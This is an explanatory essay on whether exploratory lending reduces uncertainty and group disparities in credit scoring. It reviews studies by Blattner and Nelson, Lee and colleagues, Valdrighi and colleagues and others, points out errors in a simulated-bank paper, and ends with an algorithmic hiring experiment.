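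## Which kinds of uncertainty can more lending reduce?

Making more loans addresses only some of the reasons a prediction can be uncertain or wrong. Lee and colleagues list six sources of uncertainty in an automated decision system, including doubts about which inequalities the lender should correct and the missing outcomes of refused applicants. They class most of the six as epistemic, meaning that more knowledge of some kind would help, but a lender can't always get that knowledge by lending.

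Extra loans reduce uncertainty most when the lender has made few loans to people like the applicant. The cash-paid segment in the previous section is the simplest case, because the lender had accurate records and a suitable model and needed only more borrowers.

### Thin credit files

A lender can have records of thousands of people with thin credit files and still know little about any one of them. Suppose it has lent to 10,000 people whose files were a year old, and 78% repaid. The 95% interval runs from 77.2% to 78.8%, below the 80% threshold, so the upper-bound rule refuses all new applicants with one-year files. Suppose also that half of the people with such files have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half a 61% chance, and nothing in the files tells them apart. Another 10,000 loans to people with one-year files would leave the estimate for the next applicant at about 78%.

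A loan to that applicant is more informative because it adds to her own file. If she repays, the probability that she belongs to the reliable half rises from 50% to 61%, and her estimated chance of repaying the next loan rises to 82%, which is enough for an ordinary approval. If she defaults, that chance falls to 65%. The exploration rules described so far count what the lender learns about a type of applicant but not what it learns about the individual, which other lenders can also use if the lender reports to a credit bureau.

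*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives a similar example from college admissions. Some applicants have no Advanced Placement grades because their schools don't offer the courses, so a model has less information about them. Admitting more of these applicants wouldn't supply the missing grades.

More lending doesn't correct errors in a credit file. If a bureau has mixed up two people's accounts, a new loan adds one correct entry but leaves the wrong ones in place. Lee and colleagues recommend fixing bad data at its source.

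### How much noisier are minority applicants' scores?

The most detailed evidence on thin files comes from American mortgages. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records, lender information and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. This is a rough substitute for mortgage default, because among approved applicants it picked up only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgages.

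They judged VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen non-defaulter above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.868 for the rest.

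To find out why, Blattner and Nelson split the error in a score into parts. In slightly simplified form,

*f*(*X*) − θ = [*f*(*X*) − *f*ᵍ(*X*)] + [*f*ᵍ(*X*) − *f*\*(*X*\*)] + [*f*\*(*X*\*) − θ].

θ is the applicant's true probability of default, *f* is a model fitted to everybody, and *f*ᵍ is a model fitted only to the applicant's group. *X* is the data in today's credit reports, *X*\* is the best data anyone could collect, and *f*\* is a model that uses it. The first bracket is the error from using one model for all groups, which better modelling could remove. The middle bracket comes from poor data, and the last would remain even with ideal data.

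Blattner and Nelson then built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables. The table shows the AUCs on test data for their most accurate type of model, a form of gradient-boosted trees.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One new model for everybody | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate new model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
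| One new model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Separate models and equal weights barely changed the gap. The minority group's smaller size did not explain it either. When the researchers cut the non-minority training sample to the same size, its AUC fell only from 0.887 to 0.884. A lender with this much data would gain little accuracy from more loans to similar people, but a small lender with a few hundred records might gain a lot.

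A better model still raised the AUC for minority applicants to 0.840, higher than VantageScore's AUC for everyone else, but it improved accuracy for the other group almost as much. More encouragingly, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) report in *Credit Scores* that their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better, and that it improved those borrowers' standing. Better modelling can therefore get more creditworthy minority applicants approved even if their scores remain less accurate than other people's.

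Blattner and Nelson found that differences in the thickness of credit files, past defaults and types of account explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict.

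The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted, and adding payday-loan records didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict, though their evidence is only suggestive. More lending could add to a thin credit file, but it wouldn't make incomes steadier, and an exploratory loan that ends in default would move the borrower into a category where scores are less accurate.

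### How much of the approval gap would accurate scores close?

A less accurate score doesn't necessarily cause more refusals, since lenders also look at income, savings and the property. To measure the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how borderline applicants would repay. They used the extra loans that banks make just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend throughout their local communities. Among minority borrowers, 6.9% of borderline cases defaulted, compared with 5.5% on average. Among other borrowers, the rates were 6.3% and 4.2%. A bigger gap between borderline and average borrowers suggests that the lender is better at telling good risks from bad.

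The researchers fitted a model of a lender that sees a credit score and one other signal, which represents everything else the lender knows. They estimated that the random error in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. They calculated that if the scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%. This would close 47% of the gap with other applicants, whose approval rate is 54.5%. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken refusals.

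Equal precision would raise low-income applicants' approval rate only from 35.7% to 36.5%, closing less than a twentieth of the approval gap, although according to the paper's abstract it could halve the disparities for disadvantaged groups. Mistaken approvals of low-income applicants would fall, but mistaken refusals would rise from 6.2% to 8.6%. The low-income estimates are also less reliable, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

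The scores in the calculation are precise by assumption, so it doesn't show how many more loans it would take to reach that precision. But Blattner and Nelson think that better scoring methods may not be enough and that some groups may need more chances to build a credit record, since unequal records and unequal access to credit reinforce each other.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

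The interval from a logistic regression is correct only if the model has the right form. Suppose a lender predicts repayment only from whether the applicant has been in the same job for at least a year. It has lent to 5,100 people who hadn't. Of these, 5,000 were in ordinary jobs, and 70% of them repaid. The other 100 were seasonal workers, for whom short jobs are normal, and 88% of them repaid.

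The model gives everyone with a short job history the combined repayment rate of 70.4%, with an interval from 69.1% to 71.6%. The next seasonal worker to apply therefore appears to be a bad risk, with little uncertainty. Under the upper-bound rule, the lender refuses the loan, although seasonal workers repay often enough to be profitable. Four times as many loans in the same proportions would halve the width of the interval, but it would still lie below the seasonal workers' actual repayment rate.

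The lender already has the evidence it needs. Seasonal workers' repayment record of 88 out of 100 gives an interval of about 82% to 94%, entirely above the threshold. The lender would find the mistake if it compared predicted with actual repayment for different kinds of borrower, and it could correct the mistake by adding "seasonal worker" to the model. If it had never lent to seasonal workers, it would need to make some exploratory loans to discover the problem, but the model's interval would give it no reason to.

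Lee and colleagues point out that models other than logistic regression may need intervals that rely on fewer assumptions about the model's form. These tend to be wider than logistic regression's intervals when the logistic assumptions roughly hold. Even with these intervals, a method can't estimate seasonal workers' repayment rate if it never separates them from other people with short job histories.

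### Biased records and misleading proxies

If a lender records outcomes wrongly, making more loans can also make it more confident in a mistake. Suppose 85% of a group's borrowers repay, but the lender wrongly marks one in ten of the repaid loans as a default, perhaps because some branches log late payments more strictly. The recorded repayment rate is then 76.5%. After 100 loans, the interval still includes the 80% threshold. After 10,000, it runs from 75.7% to 77.3%, and the lender confidently rejects a profitable group. Lee and colleagues build this kind of bias into their simulated bank. Exploration can't correct it unless the lender also changes how it records outcomes.

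Lenders can also misjudge applicants when a feature is a poor proxy for what the lender wants to know. Payslips, for example, may understate the income of people who are partly paid in cash. If they understate these workers' incomes by similar amounts, lending to more of them will show that they repay more often than their recorded incomes suggest, and a model that includes how people are paid can correct for the difference. If some of these workers have large undeclared incomes and others have none, more lending can correct the average prediction for the group but won't show which applicants have the extra income.

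Blattner and Nelson's separate models for each group are a partial test for this problem. If the same credit-report entry meant something very different for minority and non-minority applicants, separate models should have predicted default better. They didn't, and they relied on similar variables in similar ways. This suggests that distorted proxies are not the main reason for the accuracy gap in American mortgage scores. It doesn't rule out distortions that vary between individuals, or between smaller groups within the broad "minority" category.

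### When uncertainty and disadvantage come apart

A disadvantaged group gets little exploration bonus if the lender already has plenty of data on it. Suppose a lender has made 5,000 loans in a poor district and 74% were repaid. The upper end of the interval is 75.2%, which is still below the rate the lender requires, so it refuses further applicants with the same estimate. The district's low repayment rate may result from unfairness. Lee and colleagues give the example of job discrimination that raises women's actual credit risk. More lending would give a more precise estimate of that risk, but it wouldn't show whether the lender ought to compensate for it.

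Such cases may be common. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* describes research by the economist Nathaniel Hendren and colleagues, who linked credit scores and late payments to tax and census records for more than 25 million Americans. They found disparities in a score whose makers say it covers 94% of adults. Hendren thinks these disparities "have their roots in childhood". If so, many of the low scores reflect real differences in repayment, and exploration would mostly confirm them. Blattner and Nelson's results also suggest this, since just over half of the minority approval gap remains even when scores are equally precise.

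Lenders can also be uncertain about people who aren't disadvantaged. A well-paid engineer who has just moved to the United States or a nineteen-year-old from a rich family may have no American credit history. Rastogi and Joachims say that greater uncertainty coincides "often but not necessarily" with historical disadvantage.

Exploration also can't reach people who never apply. If most members of a group don't apply because they expect a refusal, the lender has few applicants from that group to approve. If only the most financially secure members apply, the lender will learn how those members repay and may overestimate how well the rest of the group would.

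### When lending changes the applicants

Repayment records go out of date. Loans from a boom are a poor guide to repayment in a recession. The formulas in the previous section give old and new loans equal weight, so the intervals keep shrinking as loans accumulate, even if applicants have changed. New loans reduce the uncertainty caused by outdated records, but the lender has to keep making them.

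Sometimes the lender's own rule changes the population. Applicants may pay off credit cards to raise their scores, and getting a loan can improve or ruin a borrower's finances. Researchers call this "performative prediction". Lenders can respond by retraining the model repeatedly on new data. Earlier work proved that this leads to a stable model, one that fits the population it produces, if the population reacts only mildly and the lender sees everyone's outcome.

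*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants. It proves that a single round of retraining can then produce a model as far from the right one as the available settings allow. In its example, type A applicants make up 10% of the population and type B applicants make up 90%, and everyone would repay.

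1. The model has one coefficient. Raising it increases A's predicted repayment probability and lowers B's by the same amount. At zero, both have a prediction of 50%, which is also the cut-off, so the lender approves everybody.
2. With everyone's outcomes, the lender would set the coefficient to zero.
3. If it starts with any positive coefficient, it lends only to A.
4. All the A borrowers repay, so retraining raises the coefficient to its maximum.

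The lender now refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The model is unrealistically simple because it can't predict that both types will repay. But nobody changes their behaviour in this example, so the failure comes only from the selective labels and the model.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require exploration in every round. The lender calculates a range for each refused applicant's repayment probability and trains the model to limit its error in the worst case. The range comes from approved applicants with similar features:

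α(*x*′) − *L* × distance ≤ α(*x*) ≤ α(*x*′) + *L* × distance.

α(*x*) is the refused applicant's repayment probability, α(*x*′) is an approved applicant's, and *L* is the fastest that repayment can change as features change. If people with a credit score of 700 repay 85% of the time, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point for every five points of score, then people with a score of 650 repay between 75% and 95% of the time.

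The lender can't work out *L* from approved loans alone, because two repayment patterns can be identical among approved applicants and completely different among refused ones. It also needs expert knowledge, further assumptions or some exploratory loans. In a simulation where the true *L* was 0.15, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it at 0.287 from 2,000 randomly approved applicants. The overestimate made the ranges wider than necessary, but the model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.001 from 0.336. A limited batch of random approvals may therefore be enough to make this method useful.

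The simulation used American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest. The method performed almost as well as a lender that could see every outcome. Retraining only on approved loans did worse, and adding approved loans from earlier rounds hardly helped, because the older data had much the same gaps. The method also did well when the model affected repayment, so that people repaid more often if the model gave credit scores more weight. In that case old outcomes are less reliable, so the ranges have to widen as the new model moves further from the old one.

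The simulation changed applicants' scores and repayment, but not who applied. The theory allows for a changing pool of applicants if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the pool. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that hard cut-offs can violate this condition, and that a stable model can be far from the best one. Acting on the results of exploration can also change who applies. A lender that quietly approves a few hundred people with thin credit files learns how those people repay. If it then advertises loans for people with thin files, different people may apply, and the earlier results may not hold for them.

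## What happened to group gaps in a simulated bank?

Lee and colleagues built a simulated bank so they could know whether refused applicants would have repaid and count the good borrowers each rule turns away. They conclude that even simple exploration guided by uncertainty can improve fairness measures "without explicit fairness constraints and without sacrificing utility".

The paper's results support a weaker claim. One of the exploring rules earned more than an ordinary cut-off and tended to leave smaller differences in approval rates between groups. But the most striking improvements in fairness came from a rule that doesn't explore at all, and that rule is ranked the least profitable of the five in the appendix.

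### Six sources of uncertainty

Lee and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, not a test of rules a bank could adopt. They see their main contribution as a list of the places where uncertainty enters an automated decision system.

| Source | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| Desired state | Which existing inequalities should the lender try to correct? |
| Representation | How far do the lender's records differ from the population? |
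| Measurement | How well do the recorded features measure what the lender wants to know? |
| Model | How close is the model to the best one available? |
| Prediction | How far off could the estimate for this applicant be? |
| Feedback | What would have happened if the lender had decided differently? |

The five rules in the simulation deal with model, prediction and feedback uncertainty. For the other three kinds of uncertainty, Lee and colleagues recommend talking to the people affected, collecting more data and fixing bad records. This makes the simulation slightly odd, because the biases they vary mostly concern the desired state and measurement, which they think a lender should deal with in those other ways.

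### The applicants

The standard datasets in fairness research would not have worked, because they have no outcomes for refused applicants and don't follow lending over time. Lee and colleagues therefore used invented applicants. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, had published a set of equations for generating people with chosen kinds of bias. Each applicant has a salary *R*, a city zone *Q* and a group *A*, which is 0 or 1. The equations combine these into a hidden score:

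*S* = α₁*R* − α₂*Q* − β*A* + chance.

An applicant repays if *S* is above a fixed level. The two α values set how much salary and zone matter, and β is a penalty for belonging to group 1. If β and all the other bias settings are zero, the groups repay equally often.

Historical bias changes the applicants themselves. Members of group 1 might earn less, live in worse zones, or repay less often than other people with the same salary and zone. Measurement bias changes only the records, so the bank sees salaries lower than the real ones or misses some of the group's repayments.

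The difference between historical and measurement bias matters for judging the results. Suppose 60 out of 100 men repay, and the bank's records show 45 repayments by 100 women. Under historical bias, 45 women did repay. Under measurement bias, 60 did, but the bank wrongly recorded 15 of them as defaulters. Baumann and colleagues give the example of bank clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that the two biases in repayment are mathematically equivalent in this generator. A bank that has only its own records can't tell them apart. Approving women as often as men corrects a mistake if the records are wrong, but means accepting more defaults if they are right.

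Lee and colleagues also include "interaction proxy bias", which they describe only as an interaction between a proxy and group membership. In the instructions for *BiasOnDemand*, the software that implements the generator, Baumann and colleagues define it as a form of historical bias that lowers repayment among high-salary members of group 1.

The sweep covers six bias settings, each at zero and two other strengths. Some of these biases are large. The strongest historical bias takes away 4 units of salary, which is two-thirds of the average if Lee and colleagues kept the average salary of 6 units from Baumann and colleagues' own experiments.

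### The bank and its five rules

The bank divides 20,000 applicants into quarters. In the first quarter it sees everybody's outcome and fits a logistic regression. After that it sees only the outcomes of the loans it approves, and it updates the same model each quarter.

The simulated bank's budget limits it to 80% as many loans as there are applicants who would repay. If 1,000 applicants in a quarter would repay, the bank can make 800 loans, so it would turn away 200 good borrowers even if it predicted repayment perfectly. Because of this limit, an extra loan to one group usually means one fewer for someone else.

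Lee and colleagues compare five rules:

- **Ordinary cut-off.** The bank approves applicants whose predicted repayment is high enough and never explores.
- **Random exploration.** The bank also lends to a random sample of applicants from an uncertain band between clear approval and clear refusal.
- **Probability-weighted exploration.** The bank samples from the same band but favours applicants with higher predicted repayment.
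- **Uncertainty-aware exploration.** The bank samples at random, but only from applicants whose confidence interval includes the threshold.
- **Counterfactual utility maximisation.** The bank doesn't set loans aside for exploration. It trains its model on an objective that includes the imagined results of loans it refused.

The appendix ranks the rules at the end of the simulation, with one type of bias switched on at a time. For these rankings, the bank reserves 5% of each quarter for exploration. Each figure is an average over only five random seeds, so a narrow lead may be due to chance.

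### Results by type of bias

No rule did best under every type of bias.

| Type of bias | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| None | All five rules perform similarly |
| Historical bias in repayment | Counterfactual utility brings approval rates closer together, but the ordinary cut-off has the smallest difference in accuracy |
| Measurement bias in repayment | Counterfactual utility brings approval rates closer together and almost removes the difference in accuracy |
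| Measurement bias in salary | Counterfactual utility ranks worst, and probability-weighted exploration has the smallest false-positive-rate difference |
| Interaction proxy bias | All five rules leave large differences |

The accuracy results fit the difference between the two biases in repayment. Moving towards equal approval rates makes decisions about the disadvantaged group more accurate when the records are wrong, but less accurate when the group really does repay less often. The bank's data looked much the same in both cases, so counterfactual utility narrowed the difference in approval rates whether or not the adjustment was justified.

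The bank might have achieved much of the improvement more simply by leaving group membership out of the model, which none of the five rules does. Baumann and colleagues found that this completely removed the effects of measurement bias in repayment and equalised approval rates under historical bias in repayment. The models in Lee and colleagues' simulation must have used group membership. When only repayment is biased, both groups have the same spread of salaries and zones, so a model using only those two features would approve both groups at about the same rate.

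Deleting the group column would have been a mistake when the salary records were biased, because a model with access to it can learn that a group's recorded salaries are too low and adjust for this. Baumann and colleagues found that models given this information handled the bias well, while models without it treated the groups unequally. Counterfactual utility did worst in this condition. Lee and colleagues suggest that errors in the salary data distorted its estimates of the profit from refused loans.

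No rule worked against interaction proxy bias, and more loans would probably not have helped. A logistic regression with one coefficient for salary and one for group can lower its predictions for everyone in group 1 by the same amount on the log-odds scale, but it can't lower them only for high earners. It will therefore underestimate repayment among the group's low earners and overestimate it among its high earners. To fix this, the bank would need to add a term that combines salary and group. Even then, some difference in approval rates might remain, because group 1's high earners really do repay less often in this scenario.

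### Results across all the biases

When Lee and colleagues also pooled the results from every combination of biases, uncertainty-aware and probability-weighted exploration both produced smaller gaps in approval rates than the ordinary cut-off, and the gaps varied less between combinations. This is the best evidence in the paper that exploration helps disadvantaged groups. In the main charts, however, all the rules except counterfactual utility gave very similar results, so the benefit seems to come from particular combinations of biases rather than a general improvement.

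With the counterfactual utility rule, the difference in approval rates between groups was close to zero when the bias was in repayment, but it could be very large when the bias was in the salary records. A bank that didn't know which bias it had would take a considerable risk by adopting this rule.

The difference in false-negative rates (the share of creditworthy people who are refused) was the hardest to control. Every rule produced large differences under some combinations, and counterfactual utility had the widest spread. Rules that approved more of the disadvantaged group sometimes narrowed the difference at first, then overshot in later quarters. With a fixed budget, overshooting means the bank has started refusing too many creditworthy people from the other group.

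The pooled results depend on which combinations the researchers chose. Only one of the 729 has no bias, and two-thirds include interaction proxy bias, which none of the rules can handle. A different set could have produced a noticeably different spread, and nobody knows how common each combination is among real lenders.

### Did fairness come without a loss of profit?

The main text and the appendix report different results for counterfactual utility. According to the main text, it reduced differences between groups at moderate levels of bias in repayment, at no cost to the bank. As measurement bias increased, it produced smaller differences and higher profits than the other rules. It earned less when there was no bias, but Lee and colleagues say this disadvantage disappeared even at low levels of measurement bias.

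In the appendix, they call the same rule "consistently the least profitable" and attribute this to a trade-off between fairness and profit. But the appendix rankings include measurement bias in repayment, the condition in which the main text reports higher profits for this rule. The paper doesn't discuss this conflict, which different settings might explain.

Lee and colleagues also play down the differences in profit in one of the main charts because the scale runs only from 6 to 7, but a fall from 7 to 6 would cut a lender's profit by 14%.

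The results support the main claim more strongly for probability-weighted exploration. It was the most profitable rule under nearly every type of bias, and its profits varied least across the combinations. It also had smaller differences in approval rates between groups than the ordinary cut-off. On these results, a lender would have little reason to choose the ordinary cut-off.

The extra profit may not have come from learning. The bank can lend to anyone with at least a 10% predicted chance of repaying, and a repaid loan earns 40%. If a default costs the whole loan, the bank breaks even at a 71% chance of repayment (1/1.4), so many applicants in the uncertain band may lose it money on average. The expected loss per dollar lent is 16 cents for an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and 72 cents for one with a 20% chance. If the bank samples applicants in proportion to their predicted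 chance of repaying, it picks the first applicant three times as often as the second. This would make probability-weighted exploration cheaper than random exploration even if the bank learned nothing from either.

Lee and colleagues think exploration beat the ordinary cut-off because the cut-off gathered too little data on the disadvantaged group. They could have checked this by running a version in which the bank made the same exploratory loans but ignored the results when it updated its model. Profits would have fallen if the advantage came from learning from the loans, and stayed the same if it came from the choice of borrowers.

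### An objective that rewards optimism

The problems with counterfactual utility start with what the bank trains its model to do. For each applicant, the model tries to maximise

*D* × [*Yg* − (1 − *Y*)*l*] + (1 − *D*) × [*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*].

*Y* is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if she defaults, *p* is the model's predicted probability of repayment, and *g* and *l* are the gain and loss on a loan. *D* is the decision, which varies smoothly from 0 (clear refusal) to 1 (clear approval) so that the training algorithm can adjust it in small steps.

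The first bracket is the actual profit on a loan. The second is the profit the bank would expect from lending to an applicant it refuses. It equals *p*(*g* + *l*) − *l*, which rises with *p*. The bank never sees a refused applicant's outcome, so the second bracket contains no data that could show *p* is too high. The model can therefore improve its result just by predicting that refused applicants are more likely to repay.

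This also conflicts with the utility formula earlier in the paper, which counts refusing a likely repayer as a loss. The conflict remains even after correcting the formula's swapped *g* and *l*. The table shows the value of refusing someone under each version, assuming a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 1.

| Predicted repayment | Training objective | Earlier formula, as printed | Earlier formula, corrected |
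|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 70% | −0.02 | −0.58 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.26 | −0.86 | −0.26 |

The training objective is the corrected formula with its sign reversed. When the predicted chance of repayment is 90%, refusing the applicant should count as a mistake, and the corrected formula gives the bank a penalty of 0.26. The training objective instead gives the bank a reward of 0.26, as though it had made the loan.

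Training on the corrected formula wouldn't solve the problem. Its value falls as *p* rises, so the model could improve its result by predicting worse outcomes for everyone it refused, which would make the original refusals look even better. Any objective of this kind scores the model against its own predictions, because *p* is both the prediction and the only evidence of whether it is right.

Another weakness of the objective is that it doesn't reward approving good applicants and refusing bad ones when the model's predictions are correct on average. An approved loan then has an expected profit of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, and the objective credits a refusal with the same amount, so the two terms add up to the same total whatever *D* is.

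Real defaults limit how optimistic the model can become. It uses the same coefficients for everybody, so raising its predictions for refused applicants also raises them for similar people who borrowed and defaulted. The bank also resets its threshold each quarter to fit the budget. If all predictions rise equally, the threshold rises too and the same people get loans. Only applicants whose predictions rise more than other people's benefit.

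The rule's optimism about refused applicants would explain much of the pattern in the results. When the bank has recorded too few repayments by one group, it refuses many of that group's members, and the optimism partly offsets the error. When the predictions are accurate, this optimism moves loans to worse borrowers and reduces profit. Lee and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the bank earned less under the rule when there was no bias.

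Optimism about refused applicants can be reasonable. The pseudo-label method of Pacchiano and colleagues also relies on it, but discards the assumed repayments after each batch of decisions, whereas counterfactual utility keeps the assumed profits in the model's objective permanently.

### Errors in the paper's description

The paper's text describes group 0 as the disadvantaged minority, but its equations subtract the bias penalties from group 1, which Baumann and colleagues also treat as the disadvantaged group. The contradiction doesn't affect results that depend only on the size of a difference, including the main rankings, but it does affect how to interpret the direction of a difference. Lee and colleagues subtract group 1's approval rate from group 0's and interpret a negative result as a disadvantage for the minority. If they generated the data using the equations exactly as printed,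 a negative result would mean the opposite.

The text and charts refer to ten quarters, but the list of settings gives eight. With 20,000 applicants, that means either 2,000 or 2,500 per quarter. The list also describes one setting as the number of city zones, but Baumann and colleagues define it as the importance of the zone for repayment.

The reported number of configurations, 10,935, is also wrong. Lee and colleagues list eight settings with three values each (six for bias and two for the lending rules) and five random seeds, which makes 3⁸ × 5, or 32,805 configurations. Their number would be correct if there were one fewer setting. They may have left one setting fixed, or they may have run the full set and miscounted.

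### How much was left for the bank to learn?

The case for exploration depends on the lender having too little data about a disadvantaged group. The generator has options for making one group smaller and for removing a particular kind of person from it, but Lee and colleagues list neither among the settings they vary. In Baumann and colleagues' own experiments, each group makes up half of the applicants, so the "minority" in the simulated bank may not have been a minority.

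The bank also starts with a great advantage over a real lender, because it sees every applicant's outcome in the first quarter. If there were 2,500 applicants, half from each group, it would begin with 1,250 complete records for the disadvantaged group. The 95% confidence interval around a 50% repayment rate would then extend less than three percentage points in either direction. A bank with this much data has little to gain from exploration. This probably helps explain why the exploring rules did so little to narrow group differences in the main charts, and why profits settled after the first few quarters.

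In a supplement to their paper, reprinted in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann and colleagues removed members of one group at random. This had no effect on fairness or accuracy until almost none were left. Salary and zone predicted repayment in the same way for both groups, so a model could learn about the smaller group from the larger one. Making the group smaller would therefore not have been enough to test the argument. When the researchers instead kept only the group's lower earners, large differences appeared in approval rates and in the share of good borrowers who were approved.

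Past refusals can skew a lender's records in a similar way, although a cautious bank's records are more likely to include the high earners. A simulation could test whether exploration corrects this only if the bank started with a few unrepresentative borrowers from the disadvantaged group and no information about the applicants it had refused.

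## What have tests on real data found?

Lee and colleagues invented their applicants, so they could count the good borrowers that each rule turned away. Real lending records have no repayment outcomes for refused applicants, who are the people an exploring rule would newly approve.

The simplest way to test a lending rule is to use approved loans only. Coston and colleagues note that credit scorers call this the "known good-bad" approach. It leaves out the refused applicants, whom exploration is supposed to help, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate whether they would have repaid.

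### Ways around the missing outcomes

Reweighting uses approved applicants to stand in for similar applicants whom the lender refused. Each loan is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of approval, as in Kilbertus and colleagues' exploring policies. A lender using those policies sets the chances, but a researcher working from old records has to estimate them. Suppose a new rule picks 100 salaried and 100 cash-paid applicants. The lender had approved 50 of the salaried applicants, and 45 repaid. It had approved 10 of the cash-paid applicants, and 7 repaid. Without reweighting, the estimated repayment rate is 52 out of 60, or 87%. Reweighting counts each salaried loan twice and each cash-paid loan ten times, which gives 160 out of 200, or 80%.

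Reweighting works only if every type of applicant the new rule picks had some chance of approval under the old one. It also assumes that approved and refused people with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay, which may be false if loan officers used information that the records leave out. Extrapolation, which fits a model to approved loans and uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, also needs the second assumption. In Coston and colleagues' experiments, models built by extrapolation could have smaller differences between groups than models built by reweighting.

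Comparing reviewers can help check that assumption. Suppose a firm assigns applications to reviewers at random, and a strict reviewer approves 5 in every 100 while a lenient one approves 8. The lenient reviewer's three extra approvals are borderline cases, and their outcomes show what would happen if the firm relaxed its standards slightly. If reviewers can spot good applicants in ways that the records don't capture, the strict reviewer's five should do better on average than the lenient reviewer's eight.

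The borderline estimates are right only if the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one would. Even then, the method gives no information about applicants whom every reviewer refuses. It is also no use to a lender whose software applies the same cut-off to everyone.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using data in which everyone's outcome is known. They hide the outcome of anyone a rule refuses, then use the hidden outcomes to count the rule's mistakes. If no such data exists, they can generate "semi-synthetic" outcomes from real statistics, such as the repayment rate at each credit score. Either way, they can count the mistakes exactly, but the results apply to real lending only if the people in the data resemble real applicants.

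A lender can also calculate a range for the false-negative rate without assuming anything about refused applicants. In the earlier example, the lender approved 44 of group B's 100 applicants, and 40 of them repaid. If none of the 56 refused applicants would have repaid, the group's false-negative rate is 0%. If all 56 would have, it is 56 out of 96, or 58%. For group A, where 72 approved applicants repaid and 20 applicants were refused, the range is 0% to 22%. The ranges overlap, so the lender can't tell from its records alone which group has the higher rate.

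Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a decision-maker could replace its rule with one that is more accurate and no less fair. In the version that makes no assumptions about refusals, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates between groups, which doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. They work out when the records are enough to prove that a better rule exists, and in those cases they construct one that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the refused applicants would have done.

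Such a proof is possible if, for example, a lender approved 60 of 100 similar applicants and 57 repaid. At least 57% of that type would then repay, so approving the whole type makes fewer mistakes than refusing it, whatever the other 40 would have done. (This counts a default and a missed good borrower as equally bad, which most lenders wouldn't.) But if the lender has never approved anyone of a certain type, the repayment rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Only an assumption or actual loans can narrow that range, and exploration is meant for this situation.

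Liu and colleagues also show how to use reweighting to estimate the full trade-off between accuracy and fairness when refusals depend only on recorded features. They have not yet applied either method to data.

### A test on 88,666 job applications

The fullest test of exploration comes from hiring, where a firm finds out how good an applicant is only if it grants an interview. Li and colleagues, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, used 88,666 applications made from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in business analysis, finance and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of the interviews led to a hire.

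Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms. Both used logistic regression to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept a job offer, starting with the records of 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The first, a standard "supervised learning" model, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chances. The second used the UCB rule, which adds an exploration bonus for applicants with unusual features. They then replayed the 39,947 later applications in batches of 100 and let each algorithm choose as many people as the recruiters had chosen.

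| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Their share of interviews was a third of that figure under supervised learning and nearly twice that figure under UCB. The UCB rule had no diversity target, so nothing in it limited their share of interviews to 13%.

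The bonuses for Black and Hispanic applicants were only slightly larger than average. But only one applicant in 18 got an interview, so a slightly larger bonus could move many people above the cutoff. The model also had little data, which makes bonuses larger. Li and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of interviewees who were and weren't hired. Since only about 9% were hired, this left roughly 500 records for a model with 106 features. A large lender would have far more data, so its bonuses would be smaller.

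### How reliable are the hiring rates?

The estimates of 32% and 27% come from reweighting, so they depend on the assumption that recruiters had no useful information missing from the records. This is more plausible here than in most lending, because the recruiters never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters, as the company's software reduced each application to a fixed set of fields. However, recruiters did see which university an applicant had attended, while the models had only its rank and region.

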